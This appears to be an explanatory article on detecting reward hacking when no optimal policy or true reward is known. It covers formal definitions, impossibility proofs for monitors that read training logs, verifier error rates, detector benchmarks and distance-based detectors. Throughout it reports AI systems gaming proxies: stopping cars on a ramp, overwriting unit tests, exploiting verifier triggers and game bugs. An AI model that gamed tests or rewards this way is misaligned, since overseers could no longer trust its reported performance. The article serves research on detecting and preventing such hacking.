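# Detecting reward hacking when no reference optimal policy is available

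## What reward hacking is and what is missing without a known correct policy

Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on the measure used to train or test it but fails at the task that measure is meant to represent. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so they reward something close to it that they can measure. The measurement and the real goal usually improve together early in training, but after a lot of training the agent may find ways to raise the measurement alone.

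*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 such cases. In one, designers wanted a boat in the video game Coast Runners to finish a race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Anyone watching can see the failure, because everyone knows what finishing a race looks like. Detection is much harder where nobody knows what good behaviour looks like, for instance in a road network that no engineer has optimised or a programming problem without a reference solution. A detector then lacks a *reference optimal policy*, a way of acting known to be the best for the real goal.

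### The highway merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, which has them go as fast as possible and brake when the car in front gets too close. A learned policy drives the rest. A policy, usually denoted $\pi$, is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. Here the situation is the position and speed of the controlled car and of the cars just ahead and behind, and the action is an acceleration.

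The rewards along one run, added up with later ones counting for less, make the return. Its average over many runs is the number that training pushes up:

$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor in front of the sum turns it into a weighted average of the per-step rewards.

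In a simulated highway merge, the designers want short commutes without harsh acceleration, which is the true reward. In one version of the experiment, the agent trains on a proxy reward, average speed. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars never arrived. The switch from merging to stopping came abruptly as the networks grew. Across nine proxies in four simulated environments, Pan and colleagues found five in which the true reward fell, and in four of those the fall was sudden.

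The same vocabulary applies to language models. The model is the policy, a response is an action, and the proxy is either a second model trained to predict human preferences or a verifier, such as a set of unit tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evaluators reduce many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score.

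### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two reward functions. The pair $R_1, R_2$ is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi,R_1)<J(\pi',R_1)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R_2)>J(\pi',R_2).$$

A change of policy, such as going from merging to stopping on the ramp, can raise one and lower the other.

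Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point, so the true reward is [1,1,1]. Suppose the designer instead rewards only the attic, [1,0,0], or only the attic and bedroom, [1,1,0].

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1,1,1] | Proxy [1,0,0] | Proxy [1,1,0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under [1,0,0], the robot can raise its proxy reward by giving up two rooms for one, which lowers its true reward, so that proxy is hackable. Under [1,1,0], those two choices tie. No switch that raises this proxy can lower the true reward, because the switch gains at least one point on the two rooms the proxy counts and loses at most one point on the room it omits.

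That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen on nine days out of ten, and idles on the tenth, averages 0.9 under [1,1,0] and 1.8 under the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the attic averages 1 under both, so the worse robot has the higher proxy score. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

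So almost any proxy that anyone would use is hackable in this sense, and knowing this does little to help detect hacking. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. The definition also counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward against the proxy just as much as the reverse, although training on the proxy would seldom find the first kind of policy.

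Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to what an agent actually does. They start from a trusted policy $\pi_0$ (their term is base policy), one that people find acceptable without believing it to be the best. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ only if the two correlate over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits:

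$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

The $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations under the trusted policy, and the expectation weights each state and action by how often, with discounting, that policy visits it. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ earns less true reward than the trusted policy, $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R)$. The correlation requirement excludes rewards such as $-R$, which also drives the true reward down when maximised but which nobody would call a proxy.

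In the merge, with simulated human driving as the trusted policy, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes, so average speed qualifies as a proxy. The correlation breaks down under the optimised policy, which stops on the ramp indefinitely, something human drivers hardly ever do. Laidlaw and colleagues also use this idea to derive a lower bound on the change in true reward, which depends on how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the trusted policy's.

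The choice of trusted policy matters a good deal, as the merge example shows. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the same two quantities, speed and true reward, on the same road, but over runs of their own learned policies. The correlation was negative, the only negative one in their environments. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also object to the second half of the definition. They argue that because the designer is free to choose the trusted policy, picking a very good one will class harmless policies as hacks, and that a single threshold cannot distinguish a policy just below it from one far below. They would instead grade a policy on a scale whose end points are the value of not deploying the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Both end points are amounts of true reward, so this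 scale is no easier to apply when the true reward is hidden.

### Three things that may be missing

"No ground truth" may mean that the optimal policy, the true reward, or a correctness label for each response is missing, and each absence causes different problems.

Without the optimal policy $\pi^*$, nobody can compute *regret*, the usual measure of shortfall in reinforcement learning:

$$\text{regret}(\pi)=J(\pi^*,R)-J(\pi,R)$$

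Laidlaw and colleagues give figures for a traffic simulation that show what is lost without a known optimal policy. The median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, was −2.28 for the trusted policy, −57.38 for the policy trained on average speed, and −0.93 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. If the last of these stands in for the optimum, the policy trained on average speed, which blocks the ramp, has a regret of 56.45, and the trusted policy has a regret of 1.35. This stand-in is not always good enough. In a small gridworld from the same experiments, the policy trained on the true reward scored 8.54, while one trained on the proxy, with a penalty for straying from the trusted policy, scored 9.17 and so would have negative regret.

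We can manage without measuring regret, though. Marklund and colleagues object that regret conflates suboptimal performance with harm. The trusted policy, for example, has some regret but harms nobody. Anyone who can observe the true reward can also see that −57.38 is below −2.28 without knowing the best possible score.

Losing the true reward is worse, because both formal definitions use it to compare policies. Without it, nobody can check either inequality, or even establish that the proxy correlates with the goal under the trusted policy. Only the proxy score remains, and in the merge it went up. Pan and colleagues write that in traffic control or epidemic policy, people may observe the true reward only occasionally, or never. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large preference model to stand in for the true reward and a small one as the proxy. They did not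 train a policy on the large model to get an upper limit, because they found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack that model too.

People sometimes disagree about which reward is the true one. Two studies used a simulator in which an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's expected costs as the true reward and medical risk as the proxy, so they counted their larger models as failing when those models lowered risk but raised costs. Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward and included the cost of insulin in the proxy. A policy that spends heavily to keep the patient safe is therefore a hack in the first study and a success in the second, and observing the policy cannot show which label is right.

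The third loss concerns single responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a verifier accepts or rejects each response and acceptance is the reward. Each response also has a hidden label for whether it is correct. An *accepted error* is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and the *hacked share* $q$ is the fraction of accepted responses that are errors. If the verifier accepts a fraction $p$ of all responses and never rejects a correct one, the model is correct a fraction $p(1-q)$ of the time, but only $p$ is observed during training.

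In a hypothetical training run, acceptance climbs from 60% to 80% while the hacked share of accepted responses climbs from 10% to 40%. The reward curve looks healthy, but the rate of correct responses has dropped from 54% to 48%. Without labels, nobody can compute $q$, identify the bad responses, or remove them while keeping the good ones, and Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone does not provide the missing information. A team that had measured 48% correctness would know that something was wrong, but not which accepted programs to discard.

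### Why strange behaviour settles nothing

Without a known correct policy, finding behaviour that is both high-scoring and odd is not enough to identify reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In the second game of its 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which astonished expert players and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place these unexpected solutions on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

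Expert reaction is also a poor guide to whether a policy is reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul for AlphaGo's match, recalling that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake when AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line. The paper also mentions automated searches that proposed scientific experiments which researchers dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. According to the paper, the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, so there is little reason to expect the two to look different to an outside observer.

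In Go, the result of the game is the true reward, and it resolved suspicions about Move 37 within hours. If nobody records commute times, there is no comparable result for judging a car that stops on a highway ramp. The stop is not obviously wrong either, since traffic engineers use signals to hold cars at ramps and keep the highway flowing.

One of the Atari experiments by Pan and colleagues produced both a strange but good way of playing and a bug exploit from the same proxy reward. In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane and shoots at enemies, they rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger agents shot less, survived much longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some other agents also earned a high proxy reward, but by using a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the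 simulation kept running.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector takes evidence about a policy or a run and outputs a suspicion score. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hacking case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

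One task in Polynomaly, the detection benchmark that Pan and colleagues released, has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. Their detector's AUROC of 0.81 on this task means that it ordered 17 of the 21 pairs correctly. Reordering a single pair would change the AUROC by almost 0.05, so small differences between detectors on such tasks deserve little weight.

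AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a working monitor needs a single threshold, usually one that raises few false alarms. Many studies therefore fix the false-positive rate, the share of clean cases that set off the alarm, at a level such as 5% and report the true-positive rate, the share of hacks caught. Monitors with similar AUROCs can have different true-positive rates at that level. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compares a small classifier, trained on records of agents doing command-line tasks, with language models acting as judges. Both had an AUROC of about 0.947, but at 5% false positives the classifier caught 83% of the hacks and the judges 62%. The gap arose partly because the two figures came from different sets of clean runs. On the cleaned test data, the judges caught 71% of the hacks, with an AUROC of 0.951.

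Even 83% may be less useful than it sounds if hacks are rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs contained hacks, such a detector would catch about 17 of them and raise 49 false alarms, so about three in four alarms would be wrong.

A detector can also rank cases fairly well but have a poorly set threshold. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that pools cases from six sources, the weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 but flagged 35% of the clean cases at the common threshold of 0.5. A detector can also score well on pooled cases by separating the easy hacks in one source from the easy clean cases in another, so *RH-Detect* reports an average of the per-source figures next to the pooled one.

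### Where the answers come from

Computing any of these metrics requires knowing which cases are hacks, and in practice this is unknown. Researchers get round this by building settings where they know which cases are hacks and withhold that information from the detector. In Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues estimated each policy's true reward from between 5 and 32 runs, and one of the three researchers then labelled the policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. They left out the ambiguous policies, which makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real use. The detector received a trusted policy and the policy under suspicion, but not the true reward.

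The common method with language models is to plant a loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as hacking if it earns the proxy reward while the loophole exists but fails once the loophole is removed. *SimHack* (2026) uses 992 programming problems with a flaw in the test harness, so that a model can get the same high reward by solving the problem or by overwriting the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) generalises the approach by building exploits into an environment so that a fixed check records their use. The benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes real runs of research agents with a hacking command inserted, so the exact location of the hack is known.

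A detector can learn to spot artifacts of how a dataset was built instead of the hacking itself. Some of the command-line records that Belenky and colleagues used come from agents that were instructed to hack. With those instructions still visible, a crude word count over the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97. The dataset's makers had a language model rewrite the agents' messages to remove such hints, but Belenky and colleagues still found telltale remarks in 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten runs, about a third, and discarded those runs.

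The alternative is to let models hack of their own accord and have people check the results. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, used human review for every problem that at least one automated method had flagged and treated the rest as clean. The resulting false-positive rates are trustworthy, but the number of hacks is only a lower bound, because a hack that every method misses is counted as an honest solution.

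## What the reward record alone can reveal

A team training a language model may have no planted loopholes and no human reviewers, only the data that training produces. For reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, Moya and colleagues define this training record to include every prompt, sampled response and verifier verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. It lacks only information about correctness beyond the verdicts. They prove that no program can be guaranteed to detect hacking from such a record, though the proof rests on premises that matter a good deal in practice.

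### Why the reward does not depend on the hacked share

Write $R(x,y)=1$ if the verifier accepts response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $c(x,y)=1$ if the response is correct. Training uses $R$, and nobody observes $c$. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so $c\le R$. Each response then belongs to one of three groups: correct responses ($G$), accepted errors ($H$, for hacks) and rejected responses ($N$). If the model produces the groups with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$, the acceptance rate and the hacked share are

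$$p=p_G+p_H,\qquad q=\frac{p_H}{p}.$$

The average reward is $p$. A model that gives 50 correct responses and 10 accepted errors in every 100 averages 0.6, and so does a model that gives 10 correct responses and 50 accepted errors.

To study how the groups change, Moya and colleagues idealise training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient of $p$. Acceptance can never fall on such a climb, but nothing similar holds for $q$. With a dot for the rate of change over training time, the rate of correct responses obeys

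$$\dot p_G=(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q.$$

Correctness rises with the verifier's acceptance rate and falls as the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, grows. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 10% of those are wrong. If the acceptance rate rises by one percentage point and the hacked share by two, correctness gains 0.9 points from the first change and loses 1.2 from the second. By Proposition 3.1, training produces a later policy with more reward but less correctness than an earlier one if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment in training.

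Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. They first fine-tuned the model on examples that were 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% responses the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

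### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

The hacked share rises exactly when the log odds $z=\log(p_H/p_G)$ rise, and these are easier to work with. For each group $S$, let $\bar s_S=\nabla_\theta\log\Pr(S)$ be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ raises the group's log probability fastest, and let $d=\bar s_H-\bar s_G$, the direction that most favours hacks over correct responses. Then

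$$\dot z=p(1-p)\,(L+B),\qquad L=d\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N),\qquad B=q\,\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

Moya and colleagues call $L$ the correctness-to-hack leakage and $B$ the hack bias. If all three groups have nonzero probability, the hacked share grows if and only if $L+B$ is positive (Proposition 3.2).

Hack bias arises because hacks, the incorrect responses that are accepted, also earn reward. This shifts the parameters towards producing more hacks, in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the bias is never negative. Leakage depends on how moving the model from rejected responses towards correct ones affects hacks. If that parameter change favours hacks even more than correct responses, leakage is positive and adds to the bias. If it favours correct responses over hacks, leakage is negative and may cancel or outweigh the bias.

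In the simplest case there are three possible responses, one from each group, each with its own adjustable parameter. The formula then reduces to $\dot z=(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, so the more common accepted response gains on the other. Hacks shrink as a share of accepted responses if the model starts with 40% correct responses and 20% hacks, and grow if those percentages are swapped. Acceptance starts at 60% and follows the same curve in both cases.

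Moya and colleagues tested the formula in a contextual bandit, a task in which the agent sees a prompt, picks one response and receives a reward. The task had eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, and the verifier initially accepted two thirds of the agent's choices. Here leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, so hacks gain ground from the start if they make up more than a quarter of accepted responses. When hacks started at 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

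The features of rejected responses also affect how correctness changes during training. Moya and colleagues held the starting hacked share at 30% and changed only these features. With initial leakage at +1, correctness rose briefly and then began to fall, while at −3 it rose over the whole plotted range. Two runs that start with the same acceptance rate and hacked share can therefore differ greatly in later correctness.

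A team cannot use the growth condition to detect reward hacking, because calculating $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_G$ requires knowing which accepted responses are hacks.

### Could a better proxy make detection unnecessary?

The theorem by Skalse and colleagues on random policies largely rules out finding an imperfect proxy that training can safely maximise. A policy's return is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the visit count, which is the discounted count of how often the policy takes that action in that state. The return is therefore linear in the visit counts, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and policies further along that direction score higher. If the proxy and the true reward define different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, which makes the pair hackable.

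The argument requires a set of policies that contains small variations in every direction. Random policies provide these variations because they can take any action slightly more or less often. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if one considers only policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

A language model samples its responses at random, so the theorem applies directly to verifiers. Suppose a verifier accepts both the right answer to a prompt and one wrong answer. A model that gives that wrong answer 90% of the time and otherwise fails the check earns more reward than a model that gives the right answer half the time and otherwise fails, even though the first model is worse at the task.

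Skalse and colleagues prove that when there are only finitely many policies to compare, such as a list of saved checkpoints, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They treat the true reward as a vector and rotate it gradually towards its opposite, stopping as soon as two policies whose returns used to differ have the same return. The resulting proxy is unhackable because no pair of policies has reversed order, and the tie means it isn't equivalent to the true reward.

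Their theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which mainly concerns errors in an agent's model of its environment, shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Consider a robot that can clean the attic never, on a random half of days, or every day. Any reward function ranks these three policies from most to least cleaning, from least to most, or all equally. If the true reward favours cleaning, a proxy that is not constant must therefore give either the same ranking or the reverse. The same is true of any set of two policies. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight, since a varied set of policies will easily meet the extra condition. It also derives the theorem on random policies by a different route.

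The finite-set theorem is not much help to someone who lacks the true reward, because the construction starts from it.

### Several labellings behind one log

Accepted errors can spread while the reward climbs, and the verifier's verdicts alone can't identify them. If a verifier has accepted 100 programs, all 100 might be correct, 30 might fail on inputs that the tests leave out, or those 30 might be the only correct ones. Each possibility is a labelling, an assignment of "correct" or "wrong" to every response, and each is compatible with the verdicts.

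| Labelling | Correct programs | Accepted errors | Verdicts in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 0 | 100 accepted |
| Thirty wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 accepted |
| Seventy wrong (the reverse of "thirty wrong") | 30 | 70 | 100 accepted |

Training the model in a world where all the programs are correct would produce the same log, including every gradient, as training it in a world where 30 are wrong, if the starting model, prompts, verifier and random seeds were the same. The model would sample the same first program in both worlds, and the verifier would return the same verdict because its tests do not depend on the true labels. The update to the model would therefore be the same, so the next program would be too, and this would continue for as long as training lasted.

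A monitor that reads only the log must then behave identically in the two worlds. If it raises the alarm 90% of the time when 30 programs are wrong, it also does so 90% of the time when none are, so its AUROC for telling the two worlds apart is 0.5. This is Proposition 4.1, which requires only that both labellings fit the verifier, that the model gives accepted errors some probability under one of them, and that no outside information about correctness enters training. Lengthening the log or submitting more programs to the same verifier does not help.

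If the team learns that hacks exist, it can rule out the all-correct labelling, but it still has to find the wrong programs. Proposition 4.2 compares a labelling $c_1$ with its reverse, $c_2=R-c_1$, which swaps the correct and wrong programs among those accepted. In the example, these are "thirty wrong" and "seventy wrong". Both include hacks and produce the same log, so a monitor makes the same guess about program 17 under both, and that guess is wrong under exactly one of them. If the monitor randomizes its guess, its two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is $\tfrac12$ or more. The proposition assumes that the model gives nonzero probability to both correct responses and hacks.

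Even if the team knew exactly how many programs were hacks, it could not tell from the reward record alone which ones they were. Knowing that 30 of the 100 programs were wrong would rule out any labelling with a different number of wrong programs, but program 17 could still be either correct or wrong. If the team labelled every program correct, it would be right about 70 of them without knowing which 70.

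A team might settle for less than identification and try only to make hacks rarer. Moya and colleagues call a change to training selective if it lowers the probability of hacks without lowering the probability of correct responses:

$$\dot p_H<0\quad\text{and}\quad\dot p_G\ge 0\qquad\text{whenever } p_H>0.$$

By Proposition 4.3, no controller that uses only the reward record can guarantee this under every compatible labelling. The controller makes the same update under a labelling and its reverse, so an update that removes hacks under the "thirty wrong" labelling removes correct programs under the "seventy wrong" one. As before, the result assumes that the model initially gives both groups nonzero probability and that the group probabilities change smoothly.

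Moya and colleagues illustrated this in the bandit with a penalty on the steepness of the reward, a method other researchers have proposed to counter reward hacking. They followed each run under a labelling and its reverse, starting with equal numbers of correct responses and hacks. Under one labelling, the update was never selective at penalty weights of 0, 1 or 4, and was selective less than a quarter of the time at 16. Under the reverse labelling, it was selective all the time at 0 and more than half the time at 1, but never at 4 or 16. Changing the weight could switch which labelling the update was selective under, but the update was never selective under both at once.

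A penalty for moving away from a reference model has the same limitation, although it does limit how much the probability of hacks can change. If $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the probability of hacks can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. With $K=0.02$, that is 10 percentage points. The change can be in either direction, so the bound keeps hacks rare only if they were rare in the reference model, and the log cannot show whether they were.

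### An older version of the argument

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward in each state may be a distorted version of the true one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any distortion is possible, every world with true reward $r$ has a counterpart with true reward $1-r$ in which the agent observes the same rewards. Over $t$ steps, a policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. The worst-case regret of every policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

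Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward reading when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its reward sensor. A person can tell that this reading is false, but the robot observes only that the shower gives a high reward, so it cannot rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

Everitt and colleagues concluded that designers must state how the observed reward relates to the true one. They tried assuming that certain states are free of distortion and that at most a fixed number of others are affected. Even with these assumptions, and in environments chosen to be easy, agents that used Bayesian inference to correct for the distortion could still do almost as badly as possible. Agents did better when feedback told them about the reward of states other than the one they were in, so a true assumption is not enough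 unless it is also the right kind.

### How much depends on the premises

Real verifiers reject some correct responses, contrary to what Moya and colleagues assume. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. When tests of code err, they tend to accept wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

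The monitor still fails if correct answers can be rejected, because the pairs of labellings used in the proofs remain possible, along with new labellings in which some rejected responses are correct. Correctness is no longer $p(1-q)$, because some correct responses are rejected, and a fall in hacks at constant acceptance no longer guarantees that correctness has risen.

The assumption that the verifier is fixed matters more. If engineers add tests partway through training, a program that passed the old tests may fail the new ones, and the log then contains new evidence. That evidence is only as reliable as the new tests. For MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the model samples that an extended set rejected. When people inspected such cases, only about half of the programs were wrong.

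A fixed verifier's error rate can also change greatly during training, because the model learns which mistakes the verifier rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models to add decimal numbers, using verifiers with deliberate errors. One version also accepted answers that were close to the right number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, almost every response earned the reward, and accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a correct verifier. Measuring a verifier's error rate before training therefore gives little assurance about its error rate later.

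### Knowledge that rules labellings out

The impossibility results concern guarantees that hold under every labelling compatible with the verifier, and many of these labellings are absurd. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as the judge, in which about 94% of the outputs ended up consisting of the words "Thought Process:". One compatible labelling makes this the correct answer to every question. Anyone who reads the outputs will reject that labelling, because they know that these words don't answer the questions. The record contains the outputs, but recognising them as evidence of reward hacking takes knowledge of the task that the record doesn't contain.

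Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. Task knowledge that excludes one of the paired labellings removes the obstacle in their proofs. The practical questions are then which labellings a method excludes and whether it is right to exclude them.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows how much one assumption can achieve. It treats the verifier's mistakes as random, so that every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance (the false-positive rate, FPR) and every correct response has the same, usually higher, chance (the true-positive rate, TPR). Let $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. If $J$ is above zero, the paper's model of training drives wrong responses towards extinction, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. A rising reward would then be good news. Someone who knew the two rates could even recover the proportion of correct responses, $a$, from the acceptance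 rate:

$$p=\text{FPR}+J\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{p-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

If the true-positive rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is 10%, an acceptance rate of 80% means that about 78% of responses are correct, but the log alone is not enough to calculate this figure.

If the assumption is false, the same formula gives a wrong answer. In the experiment with near-miss answers, acceptance approached 100%, and the formula, using the same rates, would have put correctness near 100% too. Other triggers did more damage. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, its final accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it before sound arithmetic, and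 accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues also found that one error pattern led to collapse, while another with a strictly higher initial error rate led only to a plateau.

Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model reached 72% with rewards reversed on 40% of mathematics questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

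New information also rules out labellings, but applying it beyond the cases it covers usually requires an assumption. If the 100 accepted programs are all different, there are $2^{100}$ ways to label them as correct or wrong. An audit that finds program 17 wrong rules out half of these, but the team learns nothing about the other 99 programs unless it also assumes that similar programs tend to share a label. Scoring the responses again under an altered check requires an assumption about which responses should still pass. Comparing the model with a trusted policy requires assumptions about how good that policy is and what a departure from it means.

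## Distance from a trusted policy

A team may already have a policy it trusts, such as a model of human driving, an earlier version of a language model, or a small network that people have watched and found acceptable. It can then measure how far a new policy departs from the trusted one without observing the true reward. The impossibility results still apply if the team relies on this measurement alone. In language-model training, the distance can be calculated from the model's probabilities, which are part of the training record, and Moya and colleagues proved that no method can distinguish a labelling from its reverse from that record. Detecting hacking from distance therefore also requires assuming that the trusted policy seldom hacks and that hacking takes a policy further from it than honest improvement does.

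### Comparing action probabilities

Pan and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with Polynomaly, their benchmark of policies for traffic control and for managing a COVID epidemic. The detector runs the suspect policy in the simulator and compares that policy's action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same situations. It makes this comparison every ten steps in the traffic runs, which last 270 steps, and at every step in the COVID runs, which last 200.

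Both of the distances they used compare two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$. One starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which becomes infinite if $P$ allows something that $Q$ rules out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

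The other is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues used in its squared form:

$$H^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2.$$

In the COVID simulator, a policy can relax, keep or tighten the current restrictions. Suppose that in some situation the suspect gives these actions probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the trusted policy gives them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and each half of the Jensen–Shannon formula contains the same divergence:

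$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}\approx 0.253.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore 0.253, out of a possible $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The squared Hellinger distance is $(\sqrt{0.7}-\sqrt{0.1})^2\approx0.271$, out of a possible 1.

A run yields many such distances, and the detector has to reduce them to one score. Suppose the suspect agrees exactly with the trusted policy on 195 of 200 steps and differs as above on the other five. Its mean squared Hellinger distance is only 0.0068, but the range, the largest distance minus the smallest, is 0.271. Now take a second policy that is slightly more likely to tighten restrictions at every step, with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) wherever the trusted policy has (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its distance is always 0.0105, so that is also its mean, and its range is zero. The second policy therefore looks more suspicious if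 the detector uses the mean, but less suspicious if it uses the range. The range also misses large differences that stay constant, since a policy that differed by 0.271 at all 200 steps would have a range of zero.

The results of Pan and colleagues show the same disagreement. The figures in the three right-hand columns are AUROCs.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
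|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted reward | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

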